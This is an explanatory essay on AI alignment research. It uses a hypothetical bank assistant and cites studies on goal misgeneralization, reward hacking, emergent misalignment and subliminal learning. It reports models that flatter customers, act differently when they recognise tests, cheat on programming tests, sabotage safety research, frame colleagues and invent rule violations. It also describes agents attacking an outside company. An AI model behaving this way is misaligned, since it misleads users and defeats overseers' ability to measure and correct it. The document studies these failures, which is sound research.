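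Suppose the bank's assistant flatters 30 per cent of real customers but only 5 per cent of those it takes to be testers, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The bank will then measure a rate of

0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 30 = 10 per cent,

which is a third of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the bank more confident in the wrong number. It could detect the problem by comparing obvious tests with requests copied from real customers. But if the two kinds of request also differ in length or subject, the bank has to match them first, or it may mistake one of those differences for test recognition.

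Asking the assistant whether it thinks it is being tested gives a rough indication of whether it suspects a test. The question may itself prompt that suspicion, so the tester should ask it only after recording the answer being studied. An assistant may also react to signs of a test without mentioning them when asked. Studies of past conversations, like that of Huang and colleagues, largely avoid this problem because the users had their own reasons for writing.

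In principle, a researcher could also use the model's activations to find the direction that separates obvious tests from real requests, ablate it, and see whether the assistant flatters more. An increase would suggest that the assistant had been holding back some flattery when it recognised a test. But the ablation might also damage the assistant's ability to judge plans, so the researcher would need a control task, like the one about animal sizes that Cho and colleagues used.

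The bank can check its whole procedure on a model with a known disposition. The developer could train a copy of the assistant to overrate plans for shops in one particular town, and give it to the bank's auditors without telling them what to look for. If they miss the favouritism, the bank should not be much reassured when they find nothing in the real assistant. Finding it would show that their methods work for at least one disposition of that kind. A disposition planted on purpose may be cruder than one that arose by accident, so the developer should also plant weak ones. It should also hand over some copies with nothing planted, to see how often the auditors raise a false alarm.

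## Locating the gap between intention and behaviour

The bank can establish through testing that its assistant keeps quiet about faults in customers' business plans, but not why. The developers may have wanted an encouraging assistant. Or they may have wanted an honest one but trained it on customers' ratings, which favoured praise. Or perhaps the customers did reward honesty, and the assistant learned something else from their ratings. Better ratings would help in the second case, but probably not in the others. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have terms for such gaps between intention and behaviour.

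### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody or something optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose, because its designer searched for a shape that keeps the water in, but it has no goal, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on a standard it explicitly represents. A route planner that compares roads by travel time is an optimizer, but a program that classifies images usually isn't.

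Training searches for parameters that do well on a training objective written by the programmers. If the resulting model is itself an optimizer, it selects its outputs according to an objective of its own. Nobody wrote this second objective, which is whatever led to good results in training. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers want. The inner alignment problem is to make the model's own objective match the training objective.

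Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner failure with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective is

O = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

In these mazes, an agent gets exactly the same score if it pursues

O′ = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

The difference appears only when somebody puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

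On this definition, only a model that searches internally can have an inner alignment problem, and it is hard to tell whether a large neural network searches internally. Others use the term more loosely. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, links inner alignment to the difference between the intended objective and the behaviour a model learns. In this looser sense, which is more practical for an investigator, a model "pursues" a goal if its behaviour reliably tends towards that goal in varied circumstances.

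### Placing values along the chain

Four things can differ between a designer's wish and a customer's experience:

1. what the designers want;
2. the training objective;
3. what the model learned to pursue;
4. what happens when people use the system.

Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the model learned that objective. Neither term covers how the model is then used. The hospital algorithm was an outer alignment failure because its developers wanted to predict health needs but trained it to predict costs.

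Intended values are those the designers want, realized values are those that result in use, and value dispositions are part of what the model learned. An embodied value, in Van de Poel's sense, has no single place on this chain, because his definition connects the designers' efforts with the results of proper use. A break in the chain usually keeps a system from embodying the value, but another component can sometimes compensate, as the review of every refusal did at the online shop.

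The end of the chain can also affect its beginning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that an AI system may influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. If the bank's customers get used to flattery, for instance, they may start to rate honest replies as rude, and the next assistant will learn from those ratings.

### The coin at the end of the level

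In a standard demonstration of an inner failure, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

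Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but pursued something other than what training had rewarded. An agent that had lost its abilities would have died or got stuck. To separate the two cases formally, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that it was pursuing some goal, which gives the path a probability p_agt(τ), averaged over the possible goals. The other is that it was following a mechanism without a goal, which gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and

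p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading straight to the target's old position. The probability was 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

Simple arithmetic shows why training did not correct the agent. Suppose the coin is in a random place in a share p of the training levels, and an agent that always runs right hits such a coin by accident with probability h. If the agent never dies, its average reward is

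10 · [(1 − p) + p · h].

With p = 0, the result is 10, the same as for an agent that looks for the coin, so the reward does not favour either agent. With p = 0.02 and h = 0.55, the result is about 9.91, a loss of less than 1 per cent. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. Randomizing more levels improved it further.

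*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the coin did not have to appear everywhere in training. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to find them anywhere. A similar agent, which had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, kept using that corner as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large area in training. Developers therefore cannot rely on a fixed amount of variety.

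The agent's success rate would not have shown what it was pursuing. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past coins instead of seeking them out, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Even the claim that the agent learned to run right needs testing, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One agent can thus contain two conflicting proxies for the intended goal.

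In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether it misgeneralized depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and its training was consistent with both. The bank's developers face the same ambiguity if every honest reply in their training data is also gentle.

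### An objective that rewards the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues distinguish inner from outer failures by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. If the score is high, the reward is at fault, and if it is low, the model has learned a different objective. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin, so its failure was inner. The hospital algorithm's failure was outer, because it did well at what its developers had trained it to do.

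The bank could ask its developer to run this test on the 100 replies in which the assistant left out a mistake it could have found. An adviser would write a second version of each reply that mentions the mistake but is otherwise as similar as possible, and the developer would score both versions with the formula it used in training. If the original, flattering version scores higher in 90 cases, the assistant learned what the ratings rewarded, and more training on the same ratings would probably make the problem worse. If the honest version usually scores higher, the assistant may have learned something else that went along with high ratings in training, such as a cheerful opening, and the developer should look for it.

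This test requires access to the training reward, which a company that buys a model seldom has. It also assumes that the reward gives sensible scores to behaviour unlike anything in training. That holds for the coin, which has a clear value wherever it is, but a program trained to predict customers' ratings may score an unfamiliar kind of reply almost arbitrarily.

### Cheating that spreads

Outer and inner failures can occur together. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training has to compress what people value into something much simpler, such as a single score or a check of the final result. Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in such a measure to earn reward without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. For example, a model learning to program can make the automatic tests pass without solving the problem.

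In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models which learned to cheat in this way on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. The models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced this spread of misbehaviour with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it hints about how to cheat and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. By the end, models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time.

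Jose and Stastny then measured the models' behaviour in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI program if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can invent such a violation. The overall misalignment score, an average of ten measures like this one, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the five training runs that included the hints but no countermeasure. The score rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

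Two measures reduced the spread. One was to repair the tests so that cheating no longer worked. The other, called inoculation prompting, was to leave the flawed tests in place and tell the model during training that its only goal was to pass them and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

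A third attempt made matters worse. Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating when asked, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability that these four runs would score highest is 1/126 ≈ 0.008, since there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. An investigator who had only asked the model for its opinion of cheating would have expected lower scores.

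Results vary widely among other models. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models cheated consistently when they received hints, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5 per cent on three other tests. The largest model hardly changed when it received hints. Inoculation prompting also gave unclear results, and the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests occurred with it. But Golechha and colleagues tried each wording in only one run, so their result on inoculation is weaker evidence than Jose and Stastny's five runs. Both teams also told many of their models how to cheat, which developers of commercial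 products are unlikely to do on purpose.

The cheating was an outer failure, since the tests rewarded it. Framing a colleague was not an outer failure, because nothing in the programming tasks rewarded it. The model must have done this because of what it learned from being rewarded for cheating. Inoculation prompting supports this reading, since it changed how the model behaved elsewhere without changing the reward or stopping the cheating. The training objective therefore does not by itself determine which dispositions a model acquires.

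### Where the two vocabularies part

The phrases "aligned with human values" and "embodies human values" differ in what they apply to and in what they require. Smart and colleagues note that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. In the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, alignment is a match between a system and what its programmers want, whether or not there is reason to want it. If the hiring company set out to exclude applicants from the poor district and its model did so perfectly, the model would be aligned with its designers and would also embody unfairness.

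A system can learn a goal that nobody intended, but on Van de Poel's account it embodies a value only if somebody intended it to. For example, nobody designed the CoinRun agent to run past coins. Großmann discusses a more serious case, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, which the evaluation organisation METR called a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but also that its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. If nobody designed the agents to attack outsiders, they embodied no disvalue on Van de Poel's account. Alignment researchers can describe what went wrong without settling whether the agents embodied a disvalue, because they need only show that the behaviour departed from what people intended.

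Alignment terms also usually describe a single model, whereas Van de Poel's definition extends to the people and rules around it. Großmann argues that even well-aligned systems can do harm through their interactions with people, institutions and each other. Suppose the bank's assistant has become completely honest. A street has 1,200 café customers a day, and a café needs 200 to survive. Four cafés share the street, so a fifth would leave each of them with

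1,200 / 5 = 240 customers.

The assistant truthfully tells a customer that her plan can work. But if it gives the same answer to four other people that week and all five open cafés alongside the four existing ones, each café will have only about 133 customers a day. All five answers are honest, so more training in honesty would not save the cafés. The assistant could warn each customer about the others only by using what they had told the bank in confidence. The bank would need a rule for such cases, such as having an adviser check for competing plans before it approves a loan.

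Großmann concludes that harm alone does not prove misalignment. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did severe damage, a critic judging by results would have to call the system misaligned, even if it had done what people wanted and nobody could have foreseen the damage. Großmann recommends setting the standard in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. A misaligned model may also do no harm because somebody stops it in time, so the absence of harm does not prove alignment.

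### Objections to the split

Alex Turner argued in 2022, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, that dividing alignment into inner and outer problems makes it harder than it has to be. He criticised the strategy of capturing what developers want in a loss function, then using it to train a system that cares only about optimizing that function. The loss function would have to be so good that a very capable system could safely pursue it to the limit. Turner thinks designing such a function is extremely hard and also unnecessary. In his view, a loss function shapes a model much as a chisel shapes wood, so it doesn't have to resemble the values it is used to produce.

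The results on inoculation prompting favour Turner, since they show that training on badly flawed tests need not make a model broadly misaligned. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) offers some further support, finding that a training objective that weights a classifier's errors by how much people mind them may not give the best training incentives. However, the paper reaches this finding using a version of the inner-outer split, separating how a classifier learns to estimate probabilities from how it turns them into predictions. The split was useful even though its two parts interfered with each other.

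Another difficulty is that papers draw the line between a bad proxy and goal misgeneralization in different places. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats alignment as one gap, between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and counts the training data as part of the proxy. On this view, CoinRun is a case of a bad proxy, because the developers supplied only levels with the coin on the right. The survey of reward hacking likewise lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, although Langosco and colleagues explicitly contrast goal misgeneralization with a badly specified reward.

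I think Turner's objection is strong against using the split as a plan for building safe systems, but much weaker against using it for diagnosis. The hospital algorithm's developers could have added millions of insurance claims without removing the bias, because the label was wrong. In CoinRun, the label was right, and adding a few different levels made a large difference. An investigator can keep this distinction as long as she says whether she counts the data as part of the objective. But she should not treat inner alignment as good in itself, because a model that cared only about passing Jose and Stastny's wrong tests would be perfectly aligned with its training objective.

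### From symptom to likely cause

Behaviour may not be enough to locate a failure. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* argues that if a model can respond to signs that it is being tested rather than used, different learned goals may produce identical behaviour in every test. Looking inside the model can then help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking showed no misalignment on the study's main measure, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model. The study calls this only suggestive evidence of an early warning, so the last two checks on a suspicious model should be a disguised test and an examination of its internals, used together.

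| Symptom | Likely place of failure | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The system does what its designers wanted, and what they wanted was harmful | The designers' intentions | Design records show that they would have counted the absence of the effect as a failure |
| The system scores well by its training objective but serves people badly | The training objective (outer failure) | The unwanted behaviour earns a high training reward, and an independent measure of the real target disagrees with the label |
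| The system acts skilfully in new conditions but towards the wrong end | What the model learned (inner failure) | The behaviour earns a low training reward, and the model follows the stand-in when a test separates it from the intended goal |
| The system acts erratically in new conditions | The model's abilities | The model also fails when somebody asks for the task directly and removes any reason to avoid it |
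| A model that cheats on its training tasks also misbehaves elsewhere | The training objective and what the model learned from it | The misbehaviour disappears after retraining with repaired tests, or with a prompt that permits the cheating |
| The model behaves well in tests and badly in use | What the model learned, if it recognises tests; otherwise a difference in conditions | Disguised tests that match real requests bring out the behaviour, and internal features differ from those of a comparison model |
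| Each output is sound, but the overall result is harmful | Users, institutions or interactions between systems | The outputs meet a standard fixed in advance, and the harm shrinks when a rule or use changes while the model stays the same |

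## Tracing a value to its source

Several organisations may have worked on a model, and any of them could have introduced a bad disposition. Suppose the bank finds that its assistant sometimes advises customers to borrow more than their plans require. A developer trained the original model on a large collection of text and then on people's ratings of its answers. A contractor fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using letters from the bank's advisers. The bank wrote the instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation. The bad advice might come from the text, the ratings, the letters, the instructions or some combination.

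### Changing one source at a time

To find out whether a source matters, the bank can change it, leave everything else as it was, and count how often the advice appears. The instructions are easiest to test, because the bank only has to remove them and submit the same plans again. To test the letters, the contractor has to repeat the fine-tuning with similar letters that never recommend an unnecessary loan. Leaving the letters out altogether would be a worse test, because the model would also lose what it learned from them about tone and format. The developer could similarly test the ratings by leaving out the cases in which raters preferred an answer that recommended a larger loan.

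The text used in the first training is the hardest source to test, because few people can afford to repeat that training for a large model. The contractor could instead take another company's base model, the model from which a later stage of training starts, and fine-tune it on the same letters. But two companies' models differ in text, size and design at once, so a difference in the results would show that the choice of base model matters, but not which feature is responsible.

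Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the advice is rare in every checkpoint before the fine-tuning and common soon after it starts, the fine-tuning brought it out. This shows when the disposition appeared but not why, because the fine-tuning introduced the letters and the training method at the same time. A disposition may also show up only under certain instructions, so the bank should test each checkpoint with and without the bank's own instructions.

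### GPT-3 and texts from other countries

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports an early attempt to trace a model's values, made in 2021 by researchers who could not change the training data. They tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, which had received little training after pretraining. The researchers had ties to ten countries and chose well-known texts from their own cultures, often ones whose values differ from those most Americans report in surveys. They asked GPT-3 to summarize each text, using two of OpenAI's ready-made prompts, "TL;DR" and "Summarize for a second grader". They ran each English text six times and most of the others more often, then discussed as a group whether the summaries had kept the original values.

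One text came from an Australian firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of the six summaries kept public safety ahead of gun ownership reasonably well. One blamed the Greens party, and one warned of the end of the right to self-defence and urged Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. The model did worse with a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's wish for a woman who resists him before she gives in. Six of nine outputs lost the criticism, including one that said women find nice men boring. The original text on *laïcité*, the French principle of secularism, presented it as a source of unity and freedom, but only one of 12 outputs did so. Others described it as a response to Islam. Half of the 20 outputs on a speech by Angela Merkel departed from her appeal to Germany's duties towards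 refugees, for instance by calling for limits on immigration.

Johnson and colleagues attribute these shifts to the training data, which was 93 per cent English and, they argue, largely American. They point out that 28.3 per cent of American respondents to the World Values Survey had carried a weapon for security, compared with 4.7 per cent of Australians. The explanation is plausible, but other sources could have produced the same summaries. "TL;DR" comes from internet forums, where political posts are often angry, so the prompt may have encouraged the warning about guns. Running the same law with a more neutral prompt would have tested this. The study also did not test texts that express mainstream American values, which would have shown whether GPT-3 distorted foreign texts more than others. GPT-3 did distort at least one American text, a speech by Malcolm X, and its output was so toxic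 that the team decided not to publish it.

The number of runs was also small. One of six summaries was altered, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.4 to 64 per cent. Johnson and colleagues reply that even rare outputs can do harm when millions of people use a model. This is true, but it doesn't help establish where the outputs came from.

Readers can disagree about whether a value has shifted. The team found that documents negotiated by many countries kept their values, including a UNESCO text that requires everyone involved with AI to reduce its environmental impact. But one of the published outputs describes AI as a powerful tool for tackling climate change and doesn't mention this duty, which another reader might count as a shift. Because the team judged the outputs together, we do not know how often independent readers would have agreed. Nobody can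 repeat the tests either, because OpenAI kept changing the model during them and has since replaced it.

### The same ratings on different base models

Later researchers could vary the base model and keep everything else the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, programs that are trained on people's choices between answers and then score new ones. Developers use these scores in post-training. A reward model is usually a language model that somebody has trained further, so its scores may reflect more than the values of the people who made the choices.

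Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or part of a word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", relatively high, while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual goals, such as "success". In one case, the same developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, but the top answer was still a form of "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model.

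The team then trained its own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training on some 77,000 comparisons. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another collection to mitigate the difference, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, a Chinese model.

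To trace the difference further back, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. Let p be the probability that Gemma answers with a certain word, and q the probability that Llama does. The difference log q − log p then works like a reward, since training Gemma to seek it would make Gemma answer more like Llama. But this difference can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

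½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

In a made-up example, a word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 scores 0.25 × 1.39 ≈ 0.35. A word with p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻⁶ scores close to zero, even though Llama is a thousand times more likely to use it. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. Pretrained-only versions of the two models also differed in how they ranked words about relationships and individual goals.

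This is good evidence that the difference began in the first training, although it does not show which texts were responsible. One-word answers are also a narrow test. A reward model that prefers "freedom" as a one-word answer may not make a chatbot give more individualist advice about a family quarrel.

### Following a model through post-training

Post-training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference optimization, it learns from comparisons between answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout both stages to find out which one shapes a model's values.

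They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, rephrasing statements as questions where necessary. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. In a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with its verdicts 92 per cent of the time. Writing v(s) for the average probability of a stance s, the drift during a stage is

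M(s) = v(s) at the end − v(s) at the start.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect. When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, its probability of being neutral on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When the same base model learned from Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality rose by only 1 point and support by 15. Each shift matched the answers in the training data. Of the sampled examples on immigration, 72.3 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration.

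Preference optimization with two popular datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal, which seems too strong given that they report a 27-point rise in support on climate change with one training method. They suspected that the effect was small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and marked one side as preferred.

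The result depended on the training method. When the supporting answers were preferred, the model drifted 53 points towards support on immigration with DPO, 15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. Testing whether ratings caused a disposition therefore requires keeping the training method fixed, since the same ratings can have a large effect or none.

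### Insecure code with and without a good reason

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training examples never mention. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned well-behaved language models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, but also began to give toxic answers to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model for programming.

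The training examples look harmless to most people. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one in which a user wants a program that fetches alerts from a web address, and the assistant adds a check that the address belongs to the user's company. But the assistant writes the dot in the company's address as a plain dot, which matches any character in a search pattern. The check therefore also accepts a lookalike address with a hyphen in place of the dot, which an attacker could register.

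Betley and colleagues used two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become toxic, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The second control shows that the flaws in the code were not enough to produce the change. An assistant helps a user who wants to study flaws by providing flawed code, but betrays a user who trusts it by slipping the same code into their work. The models apparently learned something from this difference, much as permission to cheat limited the spread of misbehaviour in Jose and Stastny's experiment. An investigator who examined the answers in the training data without the requests would miss the difference.

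The base model may also contribute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning draws on a pattern of activations the model already had. If so, the insecure code brings out a disposition that depends partly on pretraining, and the same code might affect another base model differently.

A change caused by fine-tuning may appear only under certain instructions. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the researchers added standing instructions about coding, misaligned answers appeared, and they became more common as the share of insecure code rose. A tester who left out those instructions would have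 concluded that the good examples had solved the problem.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A security expert would probably find the flaws in the insecure code, but even a careful reader may find nothing in the training data used for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal. For some animals, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

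Nief and colleagues attribute this to LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of parameters W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A,

where B is a grid with only r columns, A is a grid with only r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but with r = 8, B and A together contain only 64,000. The effect was weak when r was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it received the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when it received none. The figure before training was 8.9 per cent.

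Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect without LoRA by training all the parameters of a very small model, Pythia-160M. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 per cent of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median increase among these students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting parameters and had read their pretraining data in a different order, the share fell to 19 per cent and the median increase to 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting parameters. These results count against that as a strict rule, but sharing starting parameters clearly makes a great difference.

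The numbers contained a trace of the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in ordinary lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. An investigator could look for such a trace by comparing the suspicious lists with lists from the same teacher without the preference, but only if she knows which model wrote them. A company that trains on text from other models should therefore record which model wrote the text and what instructions it was given.

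She can also examine the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified the acquired trait from the change in the student's parameters, without using the training data. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's, such as a preference for a different colour. Most of these experiments concern animals and colours, and it is less clear how easily a serious disposition, such as a readiness to give bad financial advice, would spread this way.

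### When two sources act together

The misaligned coding model and the student that liked wolves both needed a combination of fine-tuning and instructions. The bank can test whether its assistant does too by submitting the same plans to the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without the assistant's instructions. Suppose the models recommend an unnecessarily large loan in the following shares of runs.

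| | Without the bank's instructions | With the bank's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 20% | 45% |

Fine-tuning alone adds 20 − 5 = 15 points, and the instructions alone add 6 − 5 = 1 point. If these effects simply added up, the finished assistant would recommend too large a loan in 21 per cent of runs. The actual figure is 45 per cent, so

45 − 5 − 15 − 1 = 24 points

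belong to the combination. The letters may have taught the model to recommend larger loans to ambitious customers, for example, while the instruction to be encouraging leads it to treat every customer as ambitious. Testing the two sources separately would have revealed only 16 of the 40 points by which the rate rose.

Effects on rates may multiply rather than add. Fine-tuning makes the advice 4 times as common and the instructions make it 1.2 times as common, which would give 5 × 4 × 1.2 = 24 per cent. This is still far below 45 per cent, so the combination has an additional effect whether the separate effects add or multiply.

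The bank also has to allow for chance. With 200 runs for each of the four versions, the combined effect of 24 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real. The instructions' 1-point effect on the original model has a margin of about 4.5 points, so it may be zero. These margins don't cover chance variation in the fine-tuning, so the contractor would have to repeat the fine-tuning several times to measure it. If another model generated the data, that step should be repeated too, because Nief and colleagues found that their results varied considerably with the random seed used to generate the lists.

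The measurements do not determine how to divide the 24 points between the contractor and the bank. Removing the fine-tuning from the finished assistant lowers the rate by 39 points, and removing the instructions lowers it by 25. These reductions add up to 64 points, although the rate rose by only 40, because each includes the whole effect of the combination. One could average what each source adds when it comes first and when it comes last:

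fine-tuning: (15 + 39) / 2 = 27 points;

instructions: (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 points.

The sum is now correct, but only because this method gives half of the combined effect to each source. This equal split is a convention, and the experiment does not show that it is fair.

### Who has to act

The contractor can truthfully say that the bank's instructions more than doubled the rate of bad advice, and the bank can truthfully reply that its instructions had almost no effect on the original model. We can't tell from the table which of them was at fault, because that depends on what each of them knew and had agreed to do. If the contractor had seen the instructions and still tested the model without them, it was careless. If the bank rewrote the instructions after the contractor's tests and didn't test the assistant again, the bank was careless.

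The duty to fix the system may also fall on somebody who was not at fault. The bank can withdraw its instructions today and reduce the rate from 45 to 20 per cent, while new fine-tuning may take the contractor weeks. Customers are receiving bad advice in the meantime, so the bank should act first, even if the contractor later has to pay. Van de Poel's duty to redesign a system that does systematic harm also applies whatever the source of the harm.

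Neither of them can easily change the 5 per cent that was there from the start. Only the original model's developer can retrain it, but somebody else chose to use it. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a choice about values as well as performance. This seems right when the model's values are known or a buyer could test for them. But it would be unfair to blame a buyer for a disposition that no reasonable test could have revealed at the time, which might be the case with subliminal learning.

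Tracing the advice to the letters also does not show that anyone wanted customers to borrow too much. The advisers may have written to unusually ambitious customers, for whom a larger loan made sense. But if the advisers earned a commission on every loan, the bank had given them a reason to recommend larger ones, and the assistant learned from the letters they wrote. The bank would then have to examine its own sales policy before blaming the contractor.

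## Choosing a correction

If commissions led the bank's advisers to recommend larger loans, and the assistant learned from their letters, the bank could end the commissions, replace the letters, retrain the assistant or restrict what staff use it for. These corrections differ in cost and speed, and some would hide the fault without removing it.

### Three feedback loops

Van de Poel describes three ways to respond when the values a system realizes differ from those its designers intended. He calls them feedback loops because each leads from the results of use back to an earlier decision.

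If the assistant's design is sound, the bank should change how people use it. In that case the assistant embodies the value its designers intended, but the way people use it keeps it from realizing that value. Suppose it gives good advice on business plans, but staff also ask it about mortgages, which nobody designed or tested it for. The staff have to stop asking it about mortgages, and the developers can leave the model unchanged.

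The bank should change the design if the embodied value falls short of the intended one. If the assistant recommends too large a loan to customers who follow the instructions exactly, the fault is in the design, as with the badly designed pacemaker, and training the staff will not help.

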